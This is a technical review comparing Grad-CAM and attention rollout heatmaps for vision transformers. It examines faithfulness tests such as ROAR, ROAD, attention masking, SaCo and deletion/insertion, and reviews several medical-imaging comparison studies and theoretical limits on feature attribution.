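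**Retraining.** Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019. It paints over the highest-scoring pixels in all training and test pictures, trains a new network on the altered pictures, and measures how much accuracy falls. The painted areas are no longer unfamiliar, because the new network was trained on them. Poolpol and colleagues note that several explanation methods did little better than a random ranking on this test.

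However, the heatmap was meant to explain the original network, not the new one. If we remove the lawn from every picture, the new network can learn to recognise the dogs. Its accuracy may stay high, and ROAR would then give the lawn heatmap a poor score, although the original network relied on lawns. The new network can also learn from the shape of the holes, for example if a method leaves dog-shaped holes in pictures of dogs. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since it needs new networks for every method and every share of pixels removed.

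ROAD (remove and debias) keeps the original network and fills each removed pixel with a value estimated from its neighbours, plus a little noise, so the gap is less obvious. This works best for small gaps. The middle of a large gap becomes a blur, which may be as unlike the training images as a grey square. Filling can also put back what the test was supposed to remove. If we remove one patch of a large lawn, the surrounding grass makes the filled patch green again, and the probability may hardly change. A program that generates more detailed content would have the same problem, and might even generate a new dog in the gap.

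**Attention masking.** On a ViT, we can block the patch inside the network instead of changing its pixels. The software excludes the patch before the softmax, so its attention weight is exactly zero and the weights of the remaining tokens still add up to one. It has to do this from the first layer onwards, or other tokens will already have copied some of the patch's content. Poolpol and colleagues consider this the most principled form of removal. On their breast MRI scans, masking separated the heatmaps from a random ranking much more clearly than covering patches with black squares did.

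Attention masking has limits too. A standard ViT is trained with all 196 patches of each image, so an image with only 20 of them is also unlike its training data. The remaining position embeddings still indicate which patches are missing. Ordinary convolutional networks have no attention to mask, so the method can't be used to compare a ViT with a ResNet.

Removal also shows only how the model responds when a patch is missing. If a user wants to know what would happen if the dog stood on a carpet instead, a picture of a dog on a carpet is a better test than any form of masking.

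### The salience-guided faithfulness coefficient

Wu and colleagues developed the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo) to address two weaknesses of deletion tests. These tests remove patches cumulatively, so they measure the effect of a low-ranked patch only after the higher-ranked ones are gone. They also don't account for the size of the differences between heatmap scores.

SaCo sorts the pixels by score and divides them into K groups (usually ten) of equal size. A group's score, s(G), is the sum of its pixels' scores. SaCo then replaces one group at a time with the picture's average value, leaves the rest intact, and records the drop in confidence, d(G).

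Next, it compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score causes at least as large a drop, the difference between their scores counts as positive. Otherwise, it counts as negative. With w for these signed differences, the coefficient is:

SaCo = Σ w / Σ |w|

The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. Random heatmaps should average about 0, because they order about half of the pairs correctly.

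In the lawn example, we can treat each patch as a group. The dog heatmap misorders only one pair, the dog and the lawn, with a difference of 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The other five differences add up to 1.30, so SaCo is (1.30 − 0.40) / 1.70 = 0.53. The lawn heatmap orders every pair correctly and scores 1.

Now suppose a third heatmap gives the dog 0.35, the lawn 0.33, the fence 0.20 and the sky 0.12. The order is the same as in the dog heatmap, so the deletion area is also 0.40. But the values for the dog and the lawn are almost equal, and the SaCo score is 0.95 because a wrong order lowers the score only slightly when the two values are close.

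Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on ImageNet and two smaller collections of pictures, using two sizes of ViT and a DeiT. These are the average ImageNet scores for four of them:

| Method | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Transformer-MM | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |

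Rollout scored about twice as high as Grad-CAM at every group size. Transformer-MM, which combines attention from all layers with gradients much as gradient attention rollout does, scored far higher than either. In a separate comparison, adding gradients to last-layer attention raised the score from 0.184 to 0.378, while adding the other layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245. For these models, information about the target class helped more than information from additional layers.

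The low score for Grad-CAM applies only to the version that Chefer and colleagues used as a baseline. Last-layer attention combined with its gradients, which some papers also call Grad-CAM, scored 0.378, well above rollout. Whether the study shows rollout to be more faithful than Grad-CAM therefore depends on which version is meant.

SaCo also keeps some of the problems it was meant to solve. It still paints over pixels, though only a tenth of the picture at a time when K is 10. Because it removes groups one at a time, it can miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two dogs would be enough for the label, removing one may hardly change the confidence, and SaCo will then rate both as unimportant. Deletion would reveal their importance once it had removed both.

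Wu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.22 between SaCo and four older measures, while the older measures averaged 0.48 with one another. They take this as a sign that SaCo captures something the others miss. The low correlations do show that SaCo is different, but on their own they can't show which measure is better. The results for random heatmaps are stronger evidence. These heatmaps scored near zero on SaCo in all three collections, but on the older measures they sometimes scored above established methods, including that of Chefer and colleagues.

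### When faithfulness measures contradict one another

The order in which pixels are removed can reverse a method's ranking. In the same study, Integrated Gradients was the best method on three measures that remove the most important pixels first, but the worst on the fourth, which removes the least important first.

*There is More to Attention* contains a similar case. On the photographs of Mexican buildings, AttnLRP, which passes relevance back through a transformer, had the third-best deletion score of seven methods (0.315) but by far the worst insertion score (0.552, against 0.820 for the next lowest). Judged by deletion alone, it would have seemed one of the better methods.

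*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* provides further evidence from outside image classification. It compared faithfulness measures on tabular data and found that they disagreed, which left users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation. The amount of disagreement may be different for images, because a column such as income can be replaced with a typical value, while the replacement for a patch of a photograph also has to fit its surroundings.

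*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) found that faithfulness measures disagree on text models and proposed a way to test them. A measure's "diagnosticity" is the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Estimating this requires pairs in which we already know which explanation is more faithful. A random heatmap can serve as the less faithful one, but a measure that gives random heatmaps worse scores may still not show whether Grad-CAM or rollout is more faithful.

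Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the disagreement among faithfulness measures does not come from measurement error. They sorted eight measures into three kinds, which test whether the scores predict how much the output will change, whether the output depends on the highlighted features, and whether those features are enough to support it. An explanation can do well on one kind and badly on another.

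Suppose a picture shows two dogs on a lawn, and a ViT labels it "dog" with probability 0.90. One heatmap marks only the left dog, and another marks only the lawn.

| Marked region | Probability without it | Probability with only it |
|---|---|---|
| Left dog | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Lawn | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the two heatmaps differently, and both results are correct. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the marked region is removed. Removing the lawn has the larger effect, because the right dog can replace the left one but nothing can replace the lawn, so the lawn heatmap is better on this measure. Sufficiency measures the drop when only the marked region is kept. The left dog's heatmap is better here because that dog supports the label better by itself.

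Wu and colleagues also use a measure called comprehensiveness, but theirs removes the least important pixels first, and a lower score is better. Two papers can therefore use the same name for nearly opposite tests.

Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to the reasons that US lenders must give for refusing credit, but their argument also fits heatmaps, since these too are scores for parts of an input. They conclude that the choice of measure has to be justified by what the explanation is for. If a user worries that a classifier relies on lawns, a deletion test is the better fit because it shows what happens when the lawn is removed. Insertion is better for finding out whether the dog alone is enough for the label.

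Some measures are still better than others, because a test can fail if it shows the model unfamiliar pictures or uses an unsuitable baseline. In *qZACH-ViT*, a study of small ViTs for medical images, Angelakis (2026) therefore combined removal tests with stability measures and randomisation checks, and treated no single score as decisive. When such tests disagree about Grad-CAM and rollout, averaging the scores would hide the difference between the parts of the image the output depends on and the parts that are enough to produce it.

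## What direct comparisons of the two methods found

Few studies have run both methods on the same network and scored the results. Three that did, all on medical images, reached different conclusions. One reports that attention rollout is more faithful than Grad-CAM, and another that Grad-CAM beats gradient attention rollout. In the third, Grad-CAM beat plain rollout only when Grad-CAM had access to the class.

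### Foot ulcers

Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025), in *TransUNet-GradCAM*, trained a network to outline diabetic foot ulcers in photographs. For this segmentation task, the network gives a probability for every pixel instead of one score per class. The network is a U-Net, a convolutional design that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it. Skip connections carry detail directly from the shrinking stages to the enlarging ones. Asare and colleagues inserted a six-layer transformer where the feature map is smallest. It treats the 24 by 24 map as 576 tokens.

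They compared the heatmaps on 200 photographs:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in mask | **0.871** | 0.102 |
| Pointing game | **0.959** | 0.866 |
| IoU with the wound after thresholding | 0.011 | **0.053** |
| Insertion minus deletion | −0.116 | **−0.069** |

The first three rows measure plausibility. Grad-CAM placed 87% of its total value inside the wound, but its IoU was close to zero, possibly because the region above the threshold was tiny. A region that lies entirely inside the wound but covers only 1% of it has an IoU of 0.01.

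The high energy in mask also means less here than it would for a classifier, because this network learned to give high values on the wound. A heatmap made from features near the output may just repeat the predicted outline, without showing which parts of the photograph the network used to find the wound. Asare and colleagues state that Grad-CAM used convolutional activations, but they don't name the layer.

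The last row measures faithfulness by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. A faithful heatmap should have a large insertion area and a small deletion area, so the difference should be positive, and higher is better. Both differences are negative, which means that, on average, the network predicted more wound after the test removed the heatmap's brightest pixels than after it restored them to an empty image.

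Asare and colleagues instead treat the heatmap with the score closest to zero as the most faithful. By that rule, a heatmap with a score of 0.3 would rank below one with a score of −0.069. A random heatmap would probably beat both methods. If the pixels are ranked at random, an image with 30% of its pixels left looks much the same whether the test removed the other 70% or restored the 30%. If both tests use the same fill, the two areas should be about equal and their difference about zero. The study has no random baseline to check this. Rollout still does better than Grad-CAM if higher is better, but both methods seem to have ranked the pixels worse than chance.

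The difference between the methods is also small. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, was −0.15. The p-value was 0.038, while an earlier test by Asare and colleagues on 50 of the images gave 0.058. If they added images because the earlier result was not significant, the risk of a false positive is higher than the usual 5%.

For the 50 images, the insertion area was 0.0101 for both methods, and the deletion area was 0.0203 for Grad-CAM and 0.0184 for rollout. Subtracting deletion from insertion gives about −0.010 for Grad-CAM and −0.008 for rollout, roughly a tenth of the scores for 200 images. A larger sample would not normally change an average that much, so the two calculations probably differ in a way the paper does not explain.

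Rollout also covers only the transformer in the middle of this network. Asare and colleagues retrained the network without the transformer, using five random seeds. The average Dice coefficient was 0.8078 without it and 0.8035 with it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.134). Rollout therefore describes a part of the network that this task does not seem to need. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the same problem for text models that work equally well without learned attention.

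A new network can learn to work without a transformer, so the retraining does not prove that the original network doesn't use its own. Switching off the transformer in the trained network would be a more direct test. Asare and colleagues' main reason for keeping the transformer is that it makes rollout possible, which is a weak reason if the goal is to explain how the network finds wounds. The network also has no classification token, and they don't describe how they reduced the rollout matrix to a single heatmap.

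The claim that rollout is significantly more faithful therefore has little support. The evidence that Grad-CAM's heatmap falls mostly on the wound is much stronger, but it concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Blood cells and breast ultrasound

Barekatain and Glocker compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on two classification tasks, using 520 images of blood cells from eight classes and 117 breast ultrasound images labelled normal, benign or malignant. They fine-tuned four pretrained models: a ViT-Base, a small DeiT, a DINO model and a Swin Transformer. DINO is a way of training a ViT without labels. Swin computes attention inside small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages.

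The paper states that Grad-CAM did better on all four architectures, in both insertion and deletion, and Barekatain and Glocker repeat this in their workshop slides. Their own results do not support it. Lower is better for deletion, higher is better for insertion, and bold marks the better score:

| Images | Model | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, gradient attention rollout | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, gradient attention rollout |
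|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | ViT | 0.60 | **0.42** | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Blood cells | DeiT | **0.38** | 0.52 | **0.60** | 0.45 |
| Blood cells | DINO | **0.27** | 0.36 | **0.75** | 0.45 |
| Blood cells | Swin | 0.82 | **0.60** | 0.52 | **0.56** |
| Ultrasound | ViT | 0.63 | **0.61** | **0.65** | 0.61 |
| Ultrasound | DeiT | **0.61** | 0.63 | **0.67** | 0.62 |
| Ultrasound | DINO | **0.51** | 0.60 | **0.72** | 0.62 |
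| Ultrasound | Swin | 0.65 | **0.56** | **0.69** | 0.50 |

On deletion, each method scores better in four of the eight comparisons. Gradient attention rollout scores better for ViT and Swin on both sets of images. Averaged over the four models, the two methods' deletion scores are equal at 0.60 on the ultrasound images, and gradient attention rollout's are slightly better on the blood cell images. On insertion, Grad-CAM scores better in six comparisons, worse in one and the same in one.

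Barekatain and Glocker give no confidence intervals, so a gap as small as 0.61 against 0.63 on 117 images could be chance. The gaps for ViT and Swin on the blood cells are around 0.2 and less likely to be chance.

Some of the variation may come from how Barekatain and Glocker applied the methods. They describe Grad-CAM as using "a selected transformer layer" without naming it, and the best layer can differ between models. Rollout is especially hard to apply to Swin, which has no classification token and whose windowed attention does not connect all patches to each other. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* did not apply plain rollout to Swin for these reasons. Gradient attention rollout has the same problem, and Barekatain and Glocker don't explain how they dealt with it.

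They also conclude that DINO is the easiest of the four models to explain, because it had the best Grad-CAM scores. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, warn against comparing different models this way. If one model's probabilities fall more readily than another's when pixels are removed, its deletion score will be lower for almost any heatmap. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore rescale each model's curve by its highest and lowest values before comparing models. On the blood cells, DINO also had the lowest deletion score with gradient attention rollout, so part of its advantage may come from the model rather than Grad-CAM.

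On DeiT and DINO, Grad-CAM was better than gradient attention rollout on both tests and both sets of images.

### Breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on a model that classifies MRI scans of a single breast as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A pretrained ViT processes each slice of the scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. The model was correct on only 57% of the 116 test scans. As Poolpol and colleagues point out, a heatmap can be faithful to a poor model, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

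They first compared four ways of removing patches. Three replaced the pixels with black, with white, or with the lowest intensity in the scan, and the fourth used attention masking. These are the deletion areas for the class-specific methods, where lower is better:

| Heatmap | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | **0.323** | **0.332** | **0.336** |
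| Gradient attention rollout | **0.346** | 0.327 | 0.342 | **0.336** |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

Grad-SAM weights attention maps by gradients. The GMAR row shows one of two versions, and both had the same scores here. Under attention masking, the paper reports a deletion area for this version of 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another, without explaining the difference.

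Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the test removes patches. However, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout take the first two places every time, and their confidence intervals always overlap. The methods' distance from a random ranking changes more. Grad-CAM beats a random ranking by only 0.008 with black patches but by 0.176 with attention masking. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random with black patches and clearly better with the other three ways of removing patches.

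The black and white values were outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so the model may have reacted to the unusual patches themselves. Researchers who used only black patches could have concluded that none of these heatmaps was very useful.

HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM under all four ways of removing patches. Its faithfulness guarantee does not cover ViTs. Keeping the gradient at each position did not help here, and Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients may even have removed some noise.

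A heatmap's appearance was a poor guide to these scores. In a malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues show, Grad-CAM's heatmap was more diffuse than those of the other class-specific methods but had one of the two best deletion scores.

### How much of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from the class

The comparison of removal methods covered only class-specific heatmaps, so it did not include plain rollout. Poolpol and colleagues compared plain rollout with the other methods under attention masking. To make that comparison fairer, they also created versions of the gradient methods without a target class by averaging each method's heatmaps over the three classes.

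| Heatmap | Deletion, one class | Deletion, averaged | Insertion, one class | Insertion, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |

Plain rollout scored 0.413 on deletion and 0.565 on insertion. A random ranking scored 0.512 and 0.505.

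Grad-CAM for one class scored better than plain rollout on both tests, but Grad-CAM averaged over classes scored worse on both. Averaging reduced Grad-CAM's lead over the random ranking on deletion from 0.176 to 0.037. Gradient attention rollout fell to about the level of plain rollout. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage on this model seems to come from targeting a specific class, and little from the way it combines features.

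The four-patch example shows how this can happen. Grad-CAM for "dog" gave values of 2 for the dog patch and 0 for the cat patch, while Grad-CAM for "cat" gave 0 and 3. Averaging the two heatmaps gives 1 for the dog and 1.5 for the cat, so the cat patch is the brightest, as it is in rollout. A deletion test for "dog" would remove the cat patch first, and the dog score might hardly fall.

However, Poolpol and colleagues also used absolute gradients in the averaged versions, where the ordinary versions use ReLU. A patch that counts against a class can then appear bright instead of dark, even though removing it would raise the model's confidence. Some of Grad-CAM's loss may come from this change and not from the missing class. Averaging the ordinary heatmaps, with ReLU kept, would help separate the two effects.

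Class information can improve a method's results, but it did not help every method equally. HiResCAM barely changed when averaged, and Grad-SAM improved slightly. With a target class, both scored about the same on deletion as plain rollout did without one.

*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) compares plain rollout with AGCAM, a class-specific relative of Grad-CAM, by removing all 196 patches of each photograph one at a time. The score is the area when the least important patches are removed first minus the area when the most important are removed first, so higher is better.

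| Photographs | Attention rollout | AGCAM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.369 | 0.101 |
| PASCAL VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.427 | 0.279 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.181 | 0.414 | 0.234 |

The gap more than doubles when the photographs contain objects of two classes. We would expect this if rollout marks both objects and the test covers only one. The collections also differ in other ways, but the two-class photographs were not simply harder to explain, because AGCAM scored higher on them.

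Rollout scores worse in these results partly because of what the tests measure. Deletion and insertion track the model's confidence in one class, and rollout wasn't designed to identify the evidence for one class. Its low scores are a good reason not to use it to explain why a model predicted "dog", but they are weaker evidence about whether it correctly describes how information moves through the model.

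### Other comparisons

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, plain rollout scored higher than Grad-CAM on Wu and colleagues' SaCo measure, but this result applies only to a version of Grad-CAM that works on attention weights.

Plain rollout also did better than Grad-CAM in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. The images were wafer maps, which show which chips on a silicon disc failed a test. On a small ViT, rollout had a deletion area of 0.221 (lower is better), compared with 0.492 for Grad-CAM at the last encoder layer and 0.480 for a random ranking.

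Grad-CAM's result is so close to random that its settings may have been wrong. The paper shows a blank Grad-CAM heatmap for this ViT and describes it as expected for a network that isn't convolutional. The heatmap could also be blank because the software took the patch tokens after the last attention step, where their gradients are zero. If so, the test ranked the patches in an arbitrary order, and rollout's better result is little evidence of how Grad-CAM would perform with better settings.

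Rollout's score, where lower is better, also depended on the fill. It was 0.221 when the test replaced pixels with zeros and 0.693 when it blurred them. With zeros, rollout on the ViT did much better than Grad-CAM on the three other networks in the study. With blurring, it did worse than Grad-CAM on two of them. The paper suggests that a blurred defect may still be visible enough for the classifier to recognise. Even with zeros, rollout did much worse than RISE, which scored 0.093 on the same ViT. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and records the model's confidence under each.

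Jeanneret and colleagues compared the methods on HiT, an unusual transformer in which patches do not attend to one another and only the classification token gathers information from them. The class score is therefore a sum of separate contributions from the patches, which gives HiT a heatmap of its own. The tests used insertion and deletion, each with zeros and with blurring, on photographs of cars, dogs, aircraft and pets. Grad-CAM beat a modified version of rollout in all 16 comparisons. On the car photographs with zeros, the area under the insertion curve was 0.57 for Grad-CAM and 0.49 for rollout. HiT's own heatmap did better than either, with 0.66.

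HiT is an unusual test for rollout because it prevents most movement of information between patches, and tracing that movement is rollout's main strength. The same restriction helps Grad-CAM, because a late patch token still holds mainly the content of its own part of the image. An ordinary ViT could therefore give a different result.

In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2024) compared Grad-CAM with raw attention maps and the method of Chefer and colleagues on ViT-B/16 models. They concluded that Grad-CAM was generally inadequate for ViTs and that attention maps showed promise. They judged the heatmaps by their overlap with marked regions of interest, so the result concerns plausibility. It contrasts with Grad-CAM's strong localisation on foot ulcers. They also warned that it is easy to pick examples that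 make any of these methods look good or bad.

### Which method won under which test

The table includes only comparisons of both methods on the same network. It leaves out Chung and colleagues and *What Helps---and What Hurts* because neither result covers both Grad-CAM and a form of rollout.

| Study | Test | Versions compared | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asare and colleagues | Energy in mask, pointing game | Grad-CAM on convolutional features, plain rollout | Grad-CAM |
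| Asare and colleagues | IoU with the wound | Same | Rollout, but both very low |
| Asare and colleagues | Insertion minus deletion | Same | Rollout, but both below zero |
| Barekatain and Glocker | Deletion | Grad-CAM, gradient attention rollout | Four wins each |
| Barekatain and Glocker | Insertion | Same | Grad-CAM, six wins to one |
| Poolpol and colleagues | Deletion, four ways of removing patches | Grad-CAM, gradient attention rollout | No clear winner |
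| Poolpol and colleagues | Deletion and insertion with attention masking | Grad-CAM for one class, plain rollout | Grad-CAM |
| Poolpol and colleagues | Deletion and insertion with attention masking | Grad-CAM averaged over classes, plain rollout | Rollout |
| Wu and colleagues | SaCo | Grad-CAM on attention weights, plain rollout | Rollout |
| *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* | Deletion with zeros | Grad-CAM at the last layer, plain rollout | Rollout |
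| Jeanneret and colleagues | Insertion and deletion, cars, dogs, aircraft and pets | Grad-CAM, modified rollout | Grad-CAM |

Plain rollout's two clearest wins, on SaCo and on the wafer maps, came against questionable versions of Grad-CAM. The SaCo comparison applied Grad-CAM to attention weights, and the wafer-map comparison may have used features with no gradient. Grad-CAM's clearest win over plain rollout on a standard ViT backbone, in the MRI study, disappeared when Grad-CAM was no longer given a target class. Anyone applying these results to another model should first check that the version of the method and the use of a target class match.

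## Whether both heatmaps can be right, and whether to combine them

Two heatmaps contradict each other only if they describe the same thing. *Attention Guided CAM* (2024), which introduced AGCAM, observes that explanation methods differ in what they are meant to explain. Attention rollout is meant to show how much information travels from the first attention layer to the last, while Grad-CAM is meant to show what raised the score of one class. Even so, direct comparisons usually score both methods on the same test to see which does better.

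### Why the heatmaps may not conflict

In the four-patch example, rollout is brightest on the cat and Grad-CAM for "dog" is brightest on the dog. Someone who takes both at face value would conclude that:

1. the classification token took in more information from the cat than from the dog, and
2. the dog raised the "dog" score more than any other patch did.

Both heatmaps can be right, because a network may take in a lot of information about the cat and count it against "dog", as it does in the example.

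*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) applies the same idea to bird photographs. It uses plain rollout to show where a model attends in general, and gradient-weighted rollout to show which regions count towards the predicted class. Plain rollout is class-agnostic, but the paper treats it as informative because each photograph has only one labelled object. Since both rollouts start from attention weights, a difference between them comes mainly from the gradients. A difference between plain rollout and Grad-CAM is harder to interpret, because the two methods also use different features and Grad-CAM uses only one layer.

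The two conclusions are not independent, though, because a patch can't raise the score unless some of its information reaches the classification token. A patch can be bright in rollout and dark in Grad-CAM without contradiction, since the network may take in information and hardly use it. It is more suspicious when a patch is bright in Grad-CAM and almost zero in rollout. Rollout may have underestimated the flow, or the patch token may hold content from elsewhere in the picture. In that case, both heatmaps are right only if the network reacts very strongly to a small amount of information.

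The different-questions argument also depends on which version of each method is used. Some of the Grad-CAM versions that Wall and colleagues describe use attention weights, so they partly describe routing, as rollout does. Gradient attention rollout has a target class, so the argument cannot reconcile it with Grad-CAM if the two disagree about "dog". The argument also fails for plain rollout under a caption such as "why the model predicted 'dog'". With that caption, the rollout heatmap in the example is wrong, because the cat lowered the dog score.

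### Whether each heatmap answers its own question

Rollout exactly summarizes the averaged attention matrices under its own formula, but it is less clear how well it describes the flow of information, because it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Poolpol and colleagues call it empirically motivated but not theoretically justified. In their MRI study, the classification token's attention in the last layer alone had a deletion area of 0.407 under attention masking, compared with 0.413 for rollout (lower is better). Tracing attention back through all the layers brought no measurable benefit on this model, although rollout beat last-layer attention in Wu and colleagues' SaCo results.

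Both of these tests track one class, which rollout is not supposed to explain. A fairer test would mask each patch and measure how much the classification token's final vector changes, regardless of the class score. Critics of rollout sometimes overlook this difference. *There is More to Attention* describes rollout's background signals as noisy, and *Attention Guided CAM* objects that rollout highlights regions unrelated to the classification output. If the network took in information from those regions, rollout should mark them.

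In the MRI study, Grad-CAM clearly beat a random ranking on a test of what it is meant to show. But it can fail on a particular image, as in the example from *CASE*, where its heatmaps for the two most probable classes barely differed. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) also checks a method by comparing its heatmaps for different classes.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) are more lenient. In *Why do explanations fail?*, they consider gradient-based methods with a closed formula, including Grad-CAM, faithful by design. This seems too generous, because a program can compute the Grad-CAM formula correctly and still highlight the wrong region, like the lawn in the HiResCAM example. Rollout also has a closed formula, so by the same standard every rollout heatmap would be faithful.

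Equal test scores don't prove that both heatmaps are right either. In the MRI study, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied on the deletion test with attention masking, even though Poolpol and colleagues found that the two methods' heatmaps differed noticeably for scans without a lesion. The methods may have found different but equally important evidence, or they may have missed equal amounts of it.

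Sometimes the user wants to know why the model chose "dog" over "cat". The grass in the four-patch example has a Grad-CAM value of 0.25 for both classes, so it doesn't favor either one. We can see this by subtracting the channel weights for "cat", (−0.5, 1), from those for "dog", (1, −0.5). With the resulting weights of (1.5, −1.5), the dog gets 3, the cat −4.5 and the grass 0.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes a contrastive form of gradient attention rollout that uses the softmax probability. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is proportional to the difference between the gradients of the two classes' scores, so evidence shared by both classes cancels out. The contrastive heatmap can still be similar to the ordinary one, as it was for an image with sushi and ramen where one class dominated and many others had a probability of about 5%.

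### Three theoretical results and what they cover

Three papers from 2022 help show why there may be no single best explanation, but none of their formal or technical arguments directly covers Grad-CAM or rollout.

| Result | Methods covered | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation is best for every kind of change to the input | Eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients | Excluded by name | Not discussed |
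| Some explanations can be no better than guessing | "Complete and linear" methods, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients | Not covered | Not covered |
| Explanations are underdetermined, which matters when interests conflict | LIME, SHAP and DiCE on tabular data | Only by analogy | Only by analogy |

**No overall winner.** Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that all eight methods fit a simple linear model g to the network f around an input x₀. Each method chooses the g that minimises the average mismatch:

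E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g, and E averages over the changes. The methods differ in the changes they consider and in how they measure the mismatch. For example, plain gradients correspond to tiny changes, while LIME switches features off.

However well g matches the network for one set of changes, its largest error on some other set is at least d, where d is the smallest worst-case error that any model of the same simple type could achieve over all inputs. If the network is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

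In an experiment on life-expectancy data, Han and colleagues tested how well the methods identified unimportant features. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the test replaced features with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added random noise. Which method performs best can therefore depend on how the test changes the input.

They exclude Grad-CAM because they count it among methods whose scores do not depend on the model. That fits poorly with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when they randomised the network. Using the gradient of a single score does have a weakness, though. Adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it can change the gradients and therefore the heatmap. Rollout does not fit the framework either, because it uses no output that g could match.

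**No better than guessing.** *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, a linear method scores each feature by its own function.

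Suppose a user wants to know whether the output depends on a certain pixel near its current value. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none. For any rule based only on the scores of a complete and linear method, the theorem states that:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no such rule can beat it. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. It applies to the worst case over a rich class of models, including reasonably complex neural networks, so a user might still do better on a particular network.

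Grad-CAM is not complete, because it has no baseline and its ReLU discards negative values. Rollout isn't complete either, because its patch scores in the four-patch example add up to 0.75 whatever the class scores are. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to either method, but that doesn't make them reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, on three collections of small images. These methods did about as well as random guessing, as did SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The tests changed single pixels, so the results may not carry over to patches.

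They recommend querying the model directly. If ten pixels might contain a watermark, about 20,000 evaluations would detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether small changes to those pixels affect the output, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. Masking each of a ViT's 196 patches once takes far fewer evaluations, but it only tests the effect of removing one patch at a time and can miss effects that depend on several patches together.

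*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation gives no information about a decision function unless we assume that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. A second heatmap of the same photograph doesn't justify either assumption.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision. They used several methods to explain one model's prediction for one person. SHAP gave a large score to the first of twelve features, while DiCE gave its largest score to the ninth.

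Developers debugging their own model have good reason to look for the most useful explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan has a reason to choose the one that is hardest to contest. Bordt and colleagues list several choices the bank could exploit, including the explanation method, its settings and the reference data.

Their technical argument doesn't cover images, but explaining an image classifier involves the same choices. Suppose an insurer's classifier rejects a claim based on a photograph of a damaged car. If rollout marks the dent and Grad-CAM marks the number plate, the insurer can print the rollout heatmap. The argument that the two methods answer different questions helps the insurer, which can defend that heatmap as correct even though it doesn't answer the customer's question.

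### When agreement is evidence

Krishna and colleagues found that practitioners had no principled way to resolve disagreements between explanations. One option is to trust the regions where the heatmaps agree, but this helps less if the methods tend to make the same errors.

Suppose a classifier relies on either the dog or the lawn, and each method marks the right one 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 49 out of 58 cases, or 84%. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time, so the second method adds nothing.

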